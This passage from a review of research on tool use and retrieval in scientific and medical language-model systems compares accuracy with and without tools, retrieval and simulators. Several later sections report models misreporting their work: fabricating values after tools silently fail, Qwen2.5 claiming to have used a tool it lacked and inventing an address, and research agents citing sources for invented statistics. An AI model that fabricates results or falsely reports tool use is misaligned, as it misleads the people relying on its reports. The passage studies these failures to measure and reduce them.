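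ChemCrow did worse than the unaided model on every exam set, and GPT-4o's MMLU score fell by almost half. This was partly because some of ChemCrow's public tools had stopped working and its web search cut off long results. The side-effects row suggests that tools unsuited to a task can also lower performance, since ChemCrow has no tool for predicting side effects and both models did worse with its other tools than with none.

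Yu and colleagues then went through the errors of the GPT-4o version with a chemist. On the specialised tasks, over 99% of the 102 errors came from the tools, mostly from neural networks that predict reactions or properties. The agent had chosen the right tool and passed on its wrong answer. The agent's scores for reaction prediction, retrosynthesis and side effects exactly matched those the researchers list for the best models that aren't language models. On such tasks, grounding replaces the language model's error rate with the tool's. For retrosynthesis, 58% of the answers were still marked wrong, though the test accepts only one set of ingredients and other routes may also work.

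On MMLU, over 90% of the 64 errors were reasoning errors. One question was what remains after 1.0 g of rubidium reacts with 1.0 g of bromine. The agent used Python to convert these correctly to 0.0117 moles of rubidium and 0.0063 moles of bromine. It also correctly stated that this much rubidium needs 0.00585 moles of bromine. That would leave some bromine over, but the agent concluded that the bromine would run out first. In another case, the agent ruled out option B in its analysis and then chose B.

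An unaided model can make slips like these too, but Yu and colleagues found the agent more prone to them. They suggest that choosing tools, formatting requests and reading results distracts the model from the problem, or that tool outputs sometimes confuse it. They didn't test either explanation directly, but another experiment fits the first. With five worked examples in the prompt, Claude's MMLU score with tools rose from 70.0% to 82.9%, the best result in the study, while its score without tools rose only from 76.7% to 78.6%. GPT-4o with tools also improved, to 75.7%, but stayed below GPT-4o alone. Much of the harm therefore came from how the models used the tools, and better instructions could undo some of it.

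The MMLU drop is probably larger than it would be on an ordinary exam. To save money, the researchers removed every question that all the models had answered correctly in a preliminary run. Tools did no harm there, so removing those questions makes the harm look more common.

### A simulator for water chemistry

*PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that nearly always need a tool, unlike many exam questions. PHREEQC is an open-source program that calculates how water, minerals and gases react, and engineers use it to study groundwater pollution and the mineral scale that clogs geothermal wells. Experts wrote 21 scenarios and drew 200 four-option questions from them. A question might describe a mineral dissolving in a particular solution and ask for the final pH.

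Without tools, the model picks a letter. With them, it writes an input file for PHREEQC, runs the program, reads the output and saves its choice in a file. It has at most 24 steps, and a missing or unreadable choice counts as wrong. PHREEQC is deterministic, so the same input and the same database of chemical constants always produce the same output. The reference answers also come from PHREEQC, so the test measures whether an agent can operate the simulator and would not reveal a mistake in the database.

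The output can exceed 800,000 characters, so the researchers tried two ways of giving it to the model. In the outline format, the model receives a list of section titles with line numbers and requests specific lines. In the full format, it receives the text itself, with the middle cut out if the text exceeds 100,000 characters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Answer only | Written reasoning | Simulator, outline | Simulator, full text |
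|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.0 | 38.0 | 83.5 | 83.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0 | 43.0 | 84.0 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0 | 35.0 | 72.5 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5 | 34.5 | 54.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0 | 35.0 | 54.0 | 63.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38.5 | 40.5 | 23.5 | 47.0 |

The simulator greatly raised the scores of five of the six models in both formats. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's error rate fell from 58% to 16.5%, a 72% reduction. These figures are less certain than a sample of 200 questions would suggest, because answers to questions from the same scenario tend to be right or wrong together.

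#### Why longer reasoning did not replace the simulator

Asking for written reasoning raised or lowered the scores by at most 8 points. To find a pH, PHREEQC looks up constants for every dissolved substance and solves their equations together, repeatedly adjusting the values until they agree. A model working in text would have to recall those constants accurately and do the same long calculation without error. The wrong options are also plausible numbers, so a rough estimate often can't rule them out.

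Zhang and colleagues emphasise that Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 140 times as many tokens when it reasoned, but this is a weaker test than the ratio suggests, because Sonnet's answers without reasoning were only eight tokens long. Its reasoning averaged about 1,100 tokens per question, and GPT-5.1's about 300, which is short for a hard numerical problem. Gemini is better evidence because it produced about 26,000 tokens per question, including its internal reasoning, and still got only 40.5% right.

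#### How Gemini's score fell below its baseline

With the outline format, Gemini 3 Flash dropped to 23.5%, well below its score without any tool. It used up its steps looking through the output. A typical question took nine requests to read files, compared with two in the full format, and on 117 of the 200 questions it reached the limit of 24 steps without choosing an answer. Sorting all 200 results by outcome gives a different picture from accuracy alone:

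| Gemini 3 Flash | Right | Wrong | No valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulator, answer only | 77 | 123 | 0 |
| Simulator, outline | 47 | 3 | 150 |
| Simulator, full text | 94 | 8 | 98 |

In the outline format, the simulator lowered Gemini's accuracy to the lowest in the study but also cut its wrong answers from 123 to three. When Gemini gave a valid answer, it was right 94% of the time. Some of the unreadable answers may have been wrong too, and Gemini probably finished the easier questions more often. Even so, a user who wants to avoid false results could reasonably prefer this version.

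The other models nearly always gave an answer, so most of their errors were false results. A specialist reviewed GPT-5.4's 55 failures in the outline format. In 33 of them, the model had confidently written an input file that described the wrong problem, and in 12 the right answer was in the output but the model didn't use it. PHREEQC failed to run in only three. Claude Opus made subtler mistakes. For instance, it sometimes left out a keyword that makes PHREEQC calculate the pH, so the program ran without an error message and returned the starting value, which looks like a calculated result.

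### Gains, losses and the break-even point

The simulator also spoiled some answers. In the outline format, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 70 of the answers it had got right without the simulator, lost 14 and gained 97 new ones. The effect of tools on accuracy depends on three quantities:

- *a* is the share of questions that the model answers correctly without tools.
- *r* is retention, the share of those correct answers that stay correct with tools.
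- *g* is the share of the wrong answers that tools correct.

With tools, the correct answers consist of those the model kept, which are *ar* of all the questions, and those it gained, which are (1 − *a*)*g*. So

accuracy with tools = *ar* + (1 − *a*)*g*

Subtracting the original accuracy, *a*, gives the change, (1 − *a*)*g* − *a*(1 − *r*). Tools therefore raise accuracy only if

(1 − *a*)*g* > *a*(1 − *r*)

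The left side is the share of all questions gained, and the right side is the share lost.

Claude Opus answered 84 of 200 questions correctly without the simulator (*a* = 0.42). With the simulator, it kept 70 of those 84 right answers (*r* = 0.833) and corrected 97 of the 116 wrong ones (*g* = 0.836). Its accuracy with the simulator is therefore 0.42 × 0.833 + 0.58 × 0.836 = 0.835. Overall, 48.5% of the questions went from wrong to right and 7% went from right to wrong.

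GPT-5.1 kept 46 answers, lost 32 and gained 62, so *a* = 78/200 = 0.39, *r* = 46/78 = 0.590 and *g* = 62/122 = 0.508. Its accuracy is 0.39 × 0.590 + 0.61 × 0.508 = 0.540. It gained 31% of the questions and lost 16%, so the losses cancelled about half of the gains. The next table gives the results for all five models that Zhang and colleagues analysed in this way, with the last two columns in percentages.

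| Model | Kept | Lost | Gained | Retention, *r* | Errors corrected, *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70 | 14 | 97 | 83.3 | 83.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 10 | 104 | 86.5 | 82.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 19 | 110 | 64.8 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 24 | 77 | 56.4 | 53.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 46 | 32 | 62 | 59.0 | 50.8 |

#### Better models have less to gain

As a model improves without tools, *a* rises. It then has fewer errors for the tools to correct and more right answers for them to spoil. Solving the break-even condition for *a* shows that tools help only while

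*a* < *g* / (*g* + 1 − *r*)

The limit is 55% with GPT-5.1's values of *r* and *g*, and 83% with Claude Opus's. A model that was right 80% of the time without tools, but handled them no better than GPT-5.1, would fall to about 57% with them.

This explains how the same tools could help on retrosynthesis and harm on MMLU. GPT-4o got no retrosynthesis questions right alone, so the tools couldn't turn any right answers wrong. On MMLU, its accuracy fell from 80.5% alone to 71.0% with tools. Yu and colleagues don't report retention, but the formula implies that GPT-4o kept at most 71.0/80.5, or 88%, of its right answers on MMLU, and fewer if the tools corrected any of its errors.

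But *r* and *g* usually change with the model too. A stronger model may write better input files and recognise when a result makes no sense, which raises both. Claude Opus and GPT-5.1 had almost the same accuracy without the simulator, but with it Opus corrected 84% of its errors and GPT-5.1 only 51%. They can also fall, because the errors that remain in a strong model tend to be the hard ones. The formula is exact for a finished test, but predicting how a new model will do with the same tools requires measuring *r* and *g* again.

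Exler, Raimann and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Scientific Assistants for Knowledge Extraction*, found a difference of this kind on the ChemBench chemistry questions. They gave models two tools, a search of scientific preprints and a program for converting SMILES strings. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters did best with the tools, beating its own baseline by an average of 8% per category. Two versions of DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, scored much higher than Llama and did best without the tools.

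That result fits the idea that a better model has less to gain, but it isn't a clean test because the researchers changed both how the models reasoned and which sources they had, and never ran DeepSeek with the sources alone. They also can't say whether DeepSeek wrote poor queries, ignored good material or received poor material. Recent preprints also seem a weak source for basic chemistry.

#### Lucky guesses and unstable answers

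Zhang and colleagues describe the losses as the tool turning a model's existing ability into errors. The data support this less well than they seem to, because some of the correct answers without the tool could have been guesses. Each question has four options, and GPT-5.4 scored 27.0% without the simulator, close to the 25% expected from blind guessing. It chose option B for 109 of the 200 questions, and B was right for 24 of those (22%).

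Suppose a model knows some answers and guesses blindly on the rest. To score 27% on the 200 questions, it would need to know about five answers and guess another 49 correctly. To score 42%, as Claude Opus did, it would need to know about 45 and guess 39 correctly. Losing a question it had only guessed correctly wouldn't mean the model had lost knowledge. If the simulator failed on these questions as often as it did on others, lucky guesses would account for about 12 of GPT-5.4's 19 losses and six of Claude Opus's 14. These are only rough estimates, because real models can often rule out an option or two.

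The table of gains and losses supports the same conclusion. For Claude Opus, *r* and *g* are almost equal, so with the simulator the model was right about equally often whether or not it had been right before. For the other models, *r* and *g* differ by at most about 10 points. With the simulator, GPT-5.4 was right less often on questions it had already answered correctly than on those it had missed, which is the opposite of what useful prior knowledge would produce. Either most of the earlier right answers were guesses, or the models relied so heavily on the simulator that their own knowledge made little difference.

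Answers also vary between runs with the same tools. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 with the simulator four times. It was right every time on 42 questions, wrong every time on 40, and inconsistent on the other 118. Their counts imply that a question answered correctly in one run had about a 68% chance of being answered correctly in another. GPT-5.1's retention of 59% should therefore be compared with about 68%, not 100%. Most of its apparent losses would probably have occurred without any change of tools.

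A good paired test should therefore repeat both conditions. Questions that require a written number would also be harder to answer correctly by luck than questions with four options. Retention would then be a much better measure of the errors that tools introduce.

### Laboratory questions with newer models

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with much newer models in *Science Edge Evaluation*, published in August and revised in November. The test, SEE, has 1,116 questions from chemistry, biology and materials science, based on published papers and laboratory work. Each question includes images, such as spectra, microscope pictures or gels (where molecules show up as bands), and the model has to work out what conclusion the experiment supports.

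Eleven models answered the questions with and without tools. With tools, ten of them could search the web and run code, for example to enlarge or measure part of an image. The other, Gemini 4 Argon, could only search the web. None had specialised scientific software.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Extra correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% | 56.1% | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% | 53.8% | 1 |
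| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2% | 54.5% | 14 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 48.7% | 52.7% | 45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2% | 47.0% | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.4% | 48.1% | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 41.8% | 47.8% | 68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.3% | 48.9% | 85 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 38.6% | 43.5% | 55 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 36.6% | 45.5% | 99 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.9% | 40.8% | 66 |

Every model scored higher with tools, but the three strongest gained little. With tools, GPT-6 Astra corrected 53 of its 517 errors but missed 52 of the 599 questions it had answered correctly without them. In the formula, *g* was therefore 10% and *r* was 91%, almost exactly the break-even point. Qwen3.8 Flash corrected about a quarter of its errors. Astra had fewer errors to correct, but that explains only a small part of the difference in gains. Its errors seem to have been ones that web search and code could rarely fix.

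#### What the tools corrected and what they spoiled

Over all eleven models, 1,150 answers changed from wrong to right and 681 from right to wrong. Han and colleagues had a language model propose a cause for each change from the answer's record, and experts checked its proposals. They concluded that tools had played a real part in only 708 of the corrections and 250 of the new errors, or nearly three corrections for each new error.

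The remaining changes were almost evenly balanced, with 442 corrections and 431 losses. We would expect this if most of them came from models answering differently from one run to the next, so the balance makes the experts' sorting more believable. Attributing every lost answer to the tools would have overstated the harm by a factor of almost three.

Nearly all the changes due to tools fall into a few categories:

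| Corrections (706) | Share | Losses (247) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a missing fact | 48% | Giving outside information too much weight | 48% |
| Analysing the image with code | 37% | Choosing an unsuitable search or method | 25% |
| Checking an answer by searching | 10% | Misreading an image or result | 17% |
| Calculating with code | 4% | Continuing too long or never finishing | 11% |

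Search produced most of the corrections and probably many of the losses. A web page describes what usually happens, while a SEE question is about one experiment. If the model gives the page more weight than the image, it can replace a correct reading of the data with a well-sourced statement about some other case. The new answer may be true in general, so checking only the web page wouldn't reveal the error.

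The sorting may miss some indirect harm. For GPT-6 Astra, the reviewers found no real role for tools in 11 corrections and 32 losses, and a split that uneven is unlikely to be chance. Having tools available may have distracted the model even when no particular search or calculation caused the error. Yu and colleagues suspected this kind of distraction in ChemToolAgent. A difference in settings between the two runs could also explain the imbalance.

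The study's main weakness is that the runs with and without tools sometimes differed in other ways too. Han and colleagues warn that the two runs sometimes used different interfaces to the same model. For GPT-5.5, the records don't show whether it used the same amount of reasoning in both runs. In another set of answers without tools, it got 477 right instead of 461, which would reduce its gain from tools from 85 correct answers to 69.

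Gemini 4 Argon had the best overall result, 56.1% with search, but this is weak evidence for tools. The reviewers credited search with only four of its corrections and one of its losses, so nearly all of its 13-answer improvement could be variation between runs. The weaker models' larger gains are more convincing because tools clearly contributed to most of their corrections. For the strongest models, web search and a code interpreter made little difference to the number of errors on this kind of question.

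### Tools that fit the task

The SEE and PHREEQC results seem to conflict on how much tools help strong models. In SEE the strongest gained least, while with PHREEQC the two strongest gained most. Results from *Crucible* (2026), a November benchmark of 1,078 tasks from drug and materials research, resemble those from PHREEQC. *Crucible* tests 14 models inside the software that chemists use and scores whether their submissions are valid. All 14 scored substantially lower without the tools, and the better models generally lost most.

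The explanation is probably how much a model can do without tools. In *Crucible*, the models had similar scores without tools (*a* in the formula) and differed mainly in how well they used them, so a strong model had little advantage until it could use the software. In SEE, the strong models could already interpret much of the evidence, and a general web search added little. Even with the right software, the best agent in *Crucible* earned only slightly more than half the available credit.

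*Task Alignment Outweighs Framework Choice in Scientific LLM Agents* introduced Corral, a system for testing agents on molecular simulation, machine learning, catalysis and spectroscopy. Like SciToolAgent, Corral uses embeddings to compare the text of a task with the descriptions of the available tools. Success depended heavily on how closely the two matched, and a more sophisticated agent couldn't make up for a poor match. When the model already knew the subject well, the tool-calling system could add work without any real benefit.

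By contrast, the format of the model's tool calls mattered little. A later paper that uses Corral, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), compares ReAct, the format ChemCrow uses, with structured tool calling, in which the model's API separates out the tool's name and input. The researchers kept the rest of the test identical, so a difference in scores would come from the format.

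Other parts of the software around a model with tools can change its error rate by a factor of two. On 50 of the PHREEQC questions, Zhang and colleagues compared their agent with two commercial ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80% in their agent and 60% in Anthropic's Claude Code, where half of its 20 errors were timeouts. GPT-5.4 scored 72% in their agent and 86% in OpenAI's Codex. The agents differ in their time limits, step limits and reasoning settings, so these gaps don't contradict Corral's result about formats.

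Matching by embeddings is limited too, because it compares a tool's description with the task and doesn't test whether the tool works. A reaction predictor that was wrong half the time would match a reaction question just as well as an accurate one with the same description.

### Reducing the tools' own errors

Almost all of ChemToolAgent's errors on specialised tasks came from its tools, so the obvious remedy is to improve the tools. In *ChemHAS*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to get better results from existing tools by having language models check them. Their method puts an agent in charge of a tool and tests the pair on practice questions. It then treats the pair as a new tool and puts another agent in charge of that, adding layers as long as the practice score rises. After that, it combines the best of these tools with others and repeats the process.

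The researchers tested the result on four tasks, using GPT-4o for the agents. Three of them have a clear measure of correct answers:

| Task | GPT-4o alone | One agent with tools | Stacked agents | Best specialised model listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction prediction | 1% | 87% | 90% | 91% |
| Designing a molecule from a description | 1% | 34% | 38% | 32% |
| Predicting properties | 48% | 74% | 81% | 74% |

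Ordinary tool use brought most of the improvement. For reaction prediction, stacking added three correct answers out of 100, and a specialised model without an agent did slightly better still. The gain in property prediction is more impressive because it exceeds that of the best specialised model. But Li and colleagues report only the best-performing results for each task, which tends to make a method look better than it would on new questions. Extra layers also require more computation and soon stop helping. In one molecule-design test, the score peaked at four layers.

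Stacking can work when tools make different mistakes. In one example, the agent had to give the SMILES string for cyclopropane, a ring of three carbon atoms. The first tool returned `CC1(C)CC1`, which has two extra carbon atoms attached to the ring. The agent rejected it and tried a second tool, which returned the correct string, `C1CC1`. Two tools trained on the same data might well have made the same mistake, just as the three language models all extracted the same 82 wrong triples from the diabetes guidelines.

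The agent also needs a way to tell which tool is wrong. Here, GPT-4o had written the correct string in its reasoning before it called the second tool, so it corrected the first tool's error from parametric knowledge, and the second call only confirmed the correction. It would have had much less basis for choosing between two conflicting answers if the molecule had been unfamiliar, which is when a chemist would most need the tool.

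## Studies that locate the step where grounded answers fail

A paired test can count the answers that become wrong when a model uses tools, but it does not show how the tools cause those errors. Researchers who reviewed the errors of ChemToolAgent and SEE looked for causes in the records of finished runs. Other researchers examine the process more closely. Some check the output of every step to trace a mistake in the final answer to its origin. Others deliberately change one step, for example by giving the model a false document, and measure the effect on the answer.

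### Medical retrieval, step by step

For *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts made 80,502 judgements about 800 answers. GPT-4o and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters each answered 200 questions, once with retrieval and once without. Half of the questions were real ones from patients, and the rest were long case descriptions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

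With retrieval, the prompt also contained 16 passages from sources such as PubMed, clinical guidelines, textbooks and Wikipedia. The experts compared the passages and the answers with 1,925 essential statements, the facts needed to answer the 200 questions completely.

**Retrieval.** A passage counted as relevant if it at least partly supported one essential statement. Only 22% of the retrieved passages were relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passage among the 16 retrieved. Together the passages covered 33% of the essential statements. Coverage was 40% for patients' questions and 26% for exam cases, whose many details about symptoms and history probably led the search to the wrong passages.

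**Selection.** The average question had about 3.5 relevant passages. GPT-4o cited 1.8 of them along with 2.6 irrelevant ones, and Llama cited 1.2 relevant and 1.6 irrelevant ones. Sources from outside the supplied passages made up 10% of GPT-4o's references and 38% of Llama's. The researchers could not find 77% of Llama's outside sources online, so nearly 30% of all its references were untraceable, although its prompt contained 16 real passages.

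With retrieval, the share of answers without any factual error fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. This measure is strict, because an average answer contained about 20 statements and one mistake was enough to fail it. The share of correct statements fell by only 1.6 points for GPT-4o and 1.9 for Llama. GPT-4o's 6-point fall is a net loss of 12 error-free answers, which is probably not statistically significant. It would be significant only if retrieval and chance together changed whether an answer was error-free in about 30 cases or fewer, and the number was probably higher because the models' output varied from run to run.

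The next table shows how often the answers included an essential statement, depending on what had happened to it in the earlier steps.

| Essential statement | GPT-4o without retrieval | GPT-4o with | Llama without retrieval | Llama with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passage supported it and the model cited the passage | 68.2% | 71.7% | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| A passage supported it but the model didn't cite the passage | 65.3% | 60.6% | 57.2% | 56.0% |
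| No passage supported it | 64.2% | 62.1% | 51.3% | 44.8% |

The last row covers about two-thirds of the statements. When the passages lacked a fact, Llama often left it out, even though it had included it without retrieval. This row is the best evidence in the table because it depends only on the passages. The other two rows depend on what the model cited, and a model is more likely to cite a passage for a fact that it includes, so some of the gain in the first row comes from how the rows are defined.

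Some errors began with the search. When a user asked whether poison ivy spreads between people, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama described the character. In other cases, the model misapplied a reasonable source. Without retrieval, GPT-4o judged a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL to be normal. With retrieval, it called the level abnormal because a passage gave an upper limit of 25 ng/mL, which did not apply to that case.

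#### Two fixes

Kim and colleagues also tested two remedies. They fine-tuned a small model on the experts' judgements to filter out irrelevant passages. They rewrote the search query by having the model answer the question first and searching with that answer. In a separate test, rewriting the query raised the share of passages that the filter accepted from 13% to 32%.

With both fixes, Llama scored 12 points higher on the MedMCQA exam questions than without retrieval, and 8.2 points higher on the harder MedXpertQA. GPT-4o gained 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA, but nothing on three other sets, where it already scored between 86% and 93%.

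Because the baseline for these gains is the model without retrieval, they include the effect of ordinary retrieval. Comparing Llama's scores with the same number of passages separates the two:

| Test | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Retrieval with both fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA (32 passages) | 52.8% | 62.0% | 64.8% |
| MedXpertQA (32 passages) | 13.6% | 18.0% | 21.8% |
| MedQA (16 passages) | 67.2% | 66.0% | 76.2% |

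On MedMCQA, ordinary retrieval accounts for about 9 of the 12 points. The fixes helped most on MedQA, where they turned a slight loss into a gain of 9 points. But all these tests are multiple choice, and the experts did not annotate long answers written with the fixes, so it is unclear whether the fixes would stop the fall in factual accuracy.

Both models are now old, and newer ones may handle irrelevant passages better. GPT-4o already handled them better than Llama. Its statements were correct 97.1% of the time when it cited a relevant passage and 95.2% when it cited an irrelevant one, while Llama's rate fell from 93.8% to 85.5%. The experts also judged passages from only one search program, MedCPT, although two alternatives did no better overall on the multiple-choice tests.

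The experts agreed only moderately about factual accuracy (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.512, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and agreed more about the relevance of passages (0.757). There is therefore much stronger evidence that retrieval returned mostly irrelevant passages than that it made answers less accurate.

### Assigning mistakes to agents

Systems that write long research reports have more steps where errors can arise. Typically, a searcher agent summarises web pages, a researcher agent turns the summaries into notes with citations, and an orchestrator writes the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced mistakes through three such open-source systems. They used 20 questions from a general benchmark, so the results are not specific to science.

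Their method checks each sentence only against the material that the agent received. A language model first looks for passages in that material that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the sentence counts as a hallucination, even if it happens to be true. If they do, the model checks the citations, which can fail in three ways:

- The sentence relies on material that had no citation.
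- The material had a citation, but the agent dropped it.
- The agent kept some citations but not enough to support the whole sentence.

To find the origin of a faulty sentence in the final report, the software starts with the orchestrator and works backwards until it reaches an agent that failed this check.

In Nvidia's system, AI-Q, the researcher agent made mistakes in 71% of the sampled sentences and the orchestrator in 31%. Yet the method attributed 84.7% of the errors in the final reports to the orchestrator. One reason is that many of the researcher's faulty sentences never reach the report. The method also makes this result more likely because its search stops at the first failing agent it finds. If the orchestrator drops a citation from a claim the researcher invented, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator.

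About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, and the rest were faulty citations. In TrajectoryKit, which uses a small model for every agent, 95% of the errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and cited a source that didn't contain it. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that the model's ability matters more here than how the agents are arranged, but they did not test this by swapping models.

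Combining sources seems to lead to many more errors than summarising one. Agents that summarised a single document made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sentences, while AI-Q made mistakes in 62% of sentences when it summarised several. A language model identified these mistakes, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

### Wrong and conflicting documents

Checking each step covers only the documents that models happen to receive, so researchers have to supply a false document to test its effect. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) asked six models 1,294 questions, including 249 about drug doses. It recorded each model's answer without a document, then gave the model a document with the correct value changed. The table shows what three of the models did when their own answer had been right and the document was wrong.

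| Model | Kept the right answer | Adopted the wrong value | Gave a different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% |

A model could do well on this test by ignoring every document, so Wu and colleagues also measured how often models adopted the correct value from a document when their own answer had been wrong. Claude Opus and GPT-4o both did so about 90% of the time. Claude Opus's greater resistance to false documents didn't make it worse at accepting true ones.

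Models were less likely to adopt a value that was far from their own answer, or to change an answer they had assigned a high probability. In one example, the true maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation was 30 mg, and GPT-4o's own answer was 20 mg. It rejected documents that gave 3 mg or 300 mg but accepted one that gave 45 mg. Models are thus most likely to adopt plausible errors, which readers are also least likely to notice. The percentages in the table depend on how many subtle and how many absurd changes the researchers included.

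Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, tested six open models on 920 yes-or-no health questions, using real web pages with opposite conclusions instead of altered text. For example, one page warned that vaping can cause serious lung disease, and another described it as harmless.

| Documents in the prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.4% |
| Correct one only | 91.6% |
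| Wrong one only | 42.5% |
| Correct one, then wrong one | 82.5% |
| Wrong one, then correct one | 71.4% |

The models were small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The newest did not resist false pages better than the others, and Qwen3.5's accuracy fell from 87.2% with no pages to 36.5% with only the wrong page. Reversing the order of the two pages changed between 11% and 25% of each model's answers. The models' confidence was also a poor warning of errors, since it differed from their accuracy by an average of 46 percentage points with only the wrong page, compared with 6 with only the correct one.

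The researchers then tried to predict which questions a system should decline to answer. They ranked answers by

score = 0.5 × *c* − 0.5 × *r*

where *c* is the model's confidence and *r* is a small classifier's estimate of the probability that the model is confidently wrong. When the only document was wrong, answering just the higher-scoring half of the questions gave an accuracy 20 points higher than using confidence alone. But the researchers had trained the classifier on questions with only a wrong document. A classifier trained on other combinations did slightly worse than chance at spotting errors in this case. A real system doesn't know in advance that its documents are wrong, so the practical benefit is doubtful.

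Some models follow the evidence even when it is absurd. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions about clinical trials and replaced the treatment throughout each question and trial report with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a toxic substance. All nine models, which included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, could answer "Uncertain".

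Without the reports, the models often chose "Uncertain". With them, they mostly gave the original trial's result, even though the altered reports named treatments such as a ladder or heroin. One model reinterpreted "SIM card" as a flat and possibly absorbable material. Even when the prompt urged scepticism, every model chose "Uncertain" less than 13 percentage points more often for the altered reports than for the originals. HuatuoGPT-o1 was no more sensitive to the changes, despite its medical training.

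These answers are partly right, because the questions ask what the supplied studies found. The models failed by rarely adding a warning. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that models should usually follow their source, and that it is unclear when they should stop. A rule that made models reject surprising evidence would also make them reject real discoveries.

### Too little evidence

A document can also be true but fail to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite answer, whether or not that answer is true. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to identify Ali's country, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Gemini 1.5 Pro applied this definition fairly well, matching human labels on 93% of 115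 examples.

Adding retrieved text made models much less likely to decline a question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of the questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is desirable, because the text answered many of the questions. But when the text didn't contain the answer, the models often answered wrongly instead of declining.

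Declining every question with insufficient context would be too strict, because the leading models still answered 35% to 62% of these correctly, by combining the text with what they had learned in training or by guessing. Joren and colleagues therefore used both the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence to decide when it should answer. This raised the share of correct answers, among the questions the model answered, by 2% to 10%.

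Later biomedical systems include similar checks. *MedTrust-RAG* (2025) has the model output a fixed statement that the evidence is insufficient. *BioHarness* (2026) first drafts an answer from the literature, then queries databases if confidence is low or the retrieved text doesn't seem to support the draft. For some kinds of question, it tests support by looking for the draft's words in the retrieved titles and abstracts, so a draft copied from an incorrect paper would pass.

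#### Tools that fail without an error message

Tools can also return nothing useful. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to look up fictional records, such as a patient's haemoglobin level, using tools that always failed. They counted an answer as misleading if it presented a value that the tool's output didn't support or gave a false reason for refusing.

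| What the tool returned | Misleading answers |
|---|---|
| Server error or timeout | 0% |
| Output cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Empty result | 8.1% |
| Output without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| Corrupted text in place of the value | 23.3% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% |

The model correctly reported every failure when the tool returned an error status. In the other cases, the tool returned a success status and the model had to recognise the problem from the output. Some of the misleading answers only repeated the corrupted or redacted text as if it were the value, which a user would probably notice.

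Sethi and colleagues then told the model to begin each answer with a line stating whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED". The overall rate of misleading answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. But every lookup in the test failed, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly. The experiment doesn't show how often the instruction would make a model reject a good result.

A status line might not help with subtler failures, such as the PHREEQC runs in which Claude Opus left out a keyword, because nothing in the output is visibly wrong.

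### Wrong inputs and invented tool calls

An error can also start in the model's request. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, changed one input in an agent's first tool call after the model had written it, for example by replacing London with Manchester or a drug with a related one. The tools were simulators for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. In 1,085 pairs of runs with the same model and task, the change raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. In pairs where every call in the altered run executed without an error message, the increase was 44.7 percentage points.

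Gurram got these figures by comparing each answer with the simulator's correct output. Grading by a panel of language models put the increase at only 2.5 points. The panel's reference texts described the task but did not contain the answer, so the panel could not distinguish correct temperatures from incorrect ones. As with ChemCrow's grader, poor grading hid most of a large effect.

#### The Reasoning Trap

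Some models call tools that don't exist. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Reasoning Trap* with requests that each needed one of 296 tools. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response was to say that the necessary tool was missing. When asked to find a restaurant's address with a tool it didn't have, Qwen2.5 claimed to have used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

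The researchers ran four experiments on whether better reasoning makes this more common:

1. They trained Qwen2.5 on tool tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. Its use of missing or irrelevant tools increased as its task performance improved.
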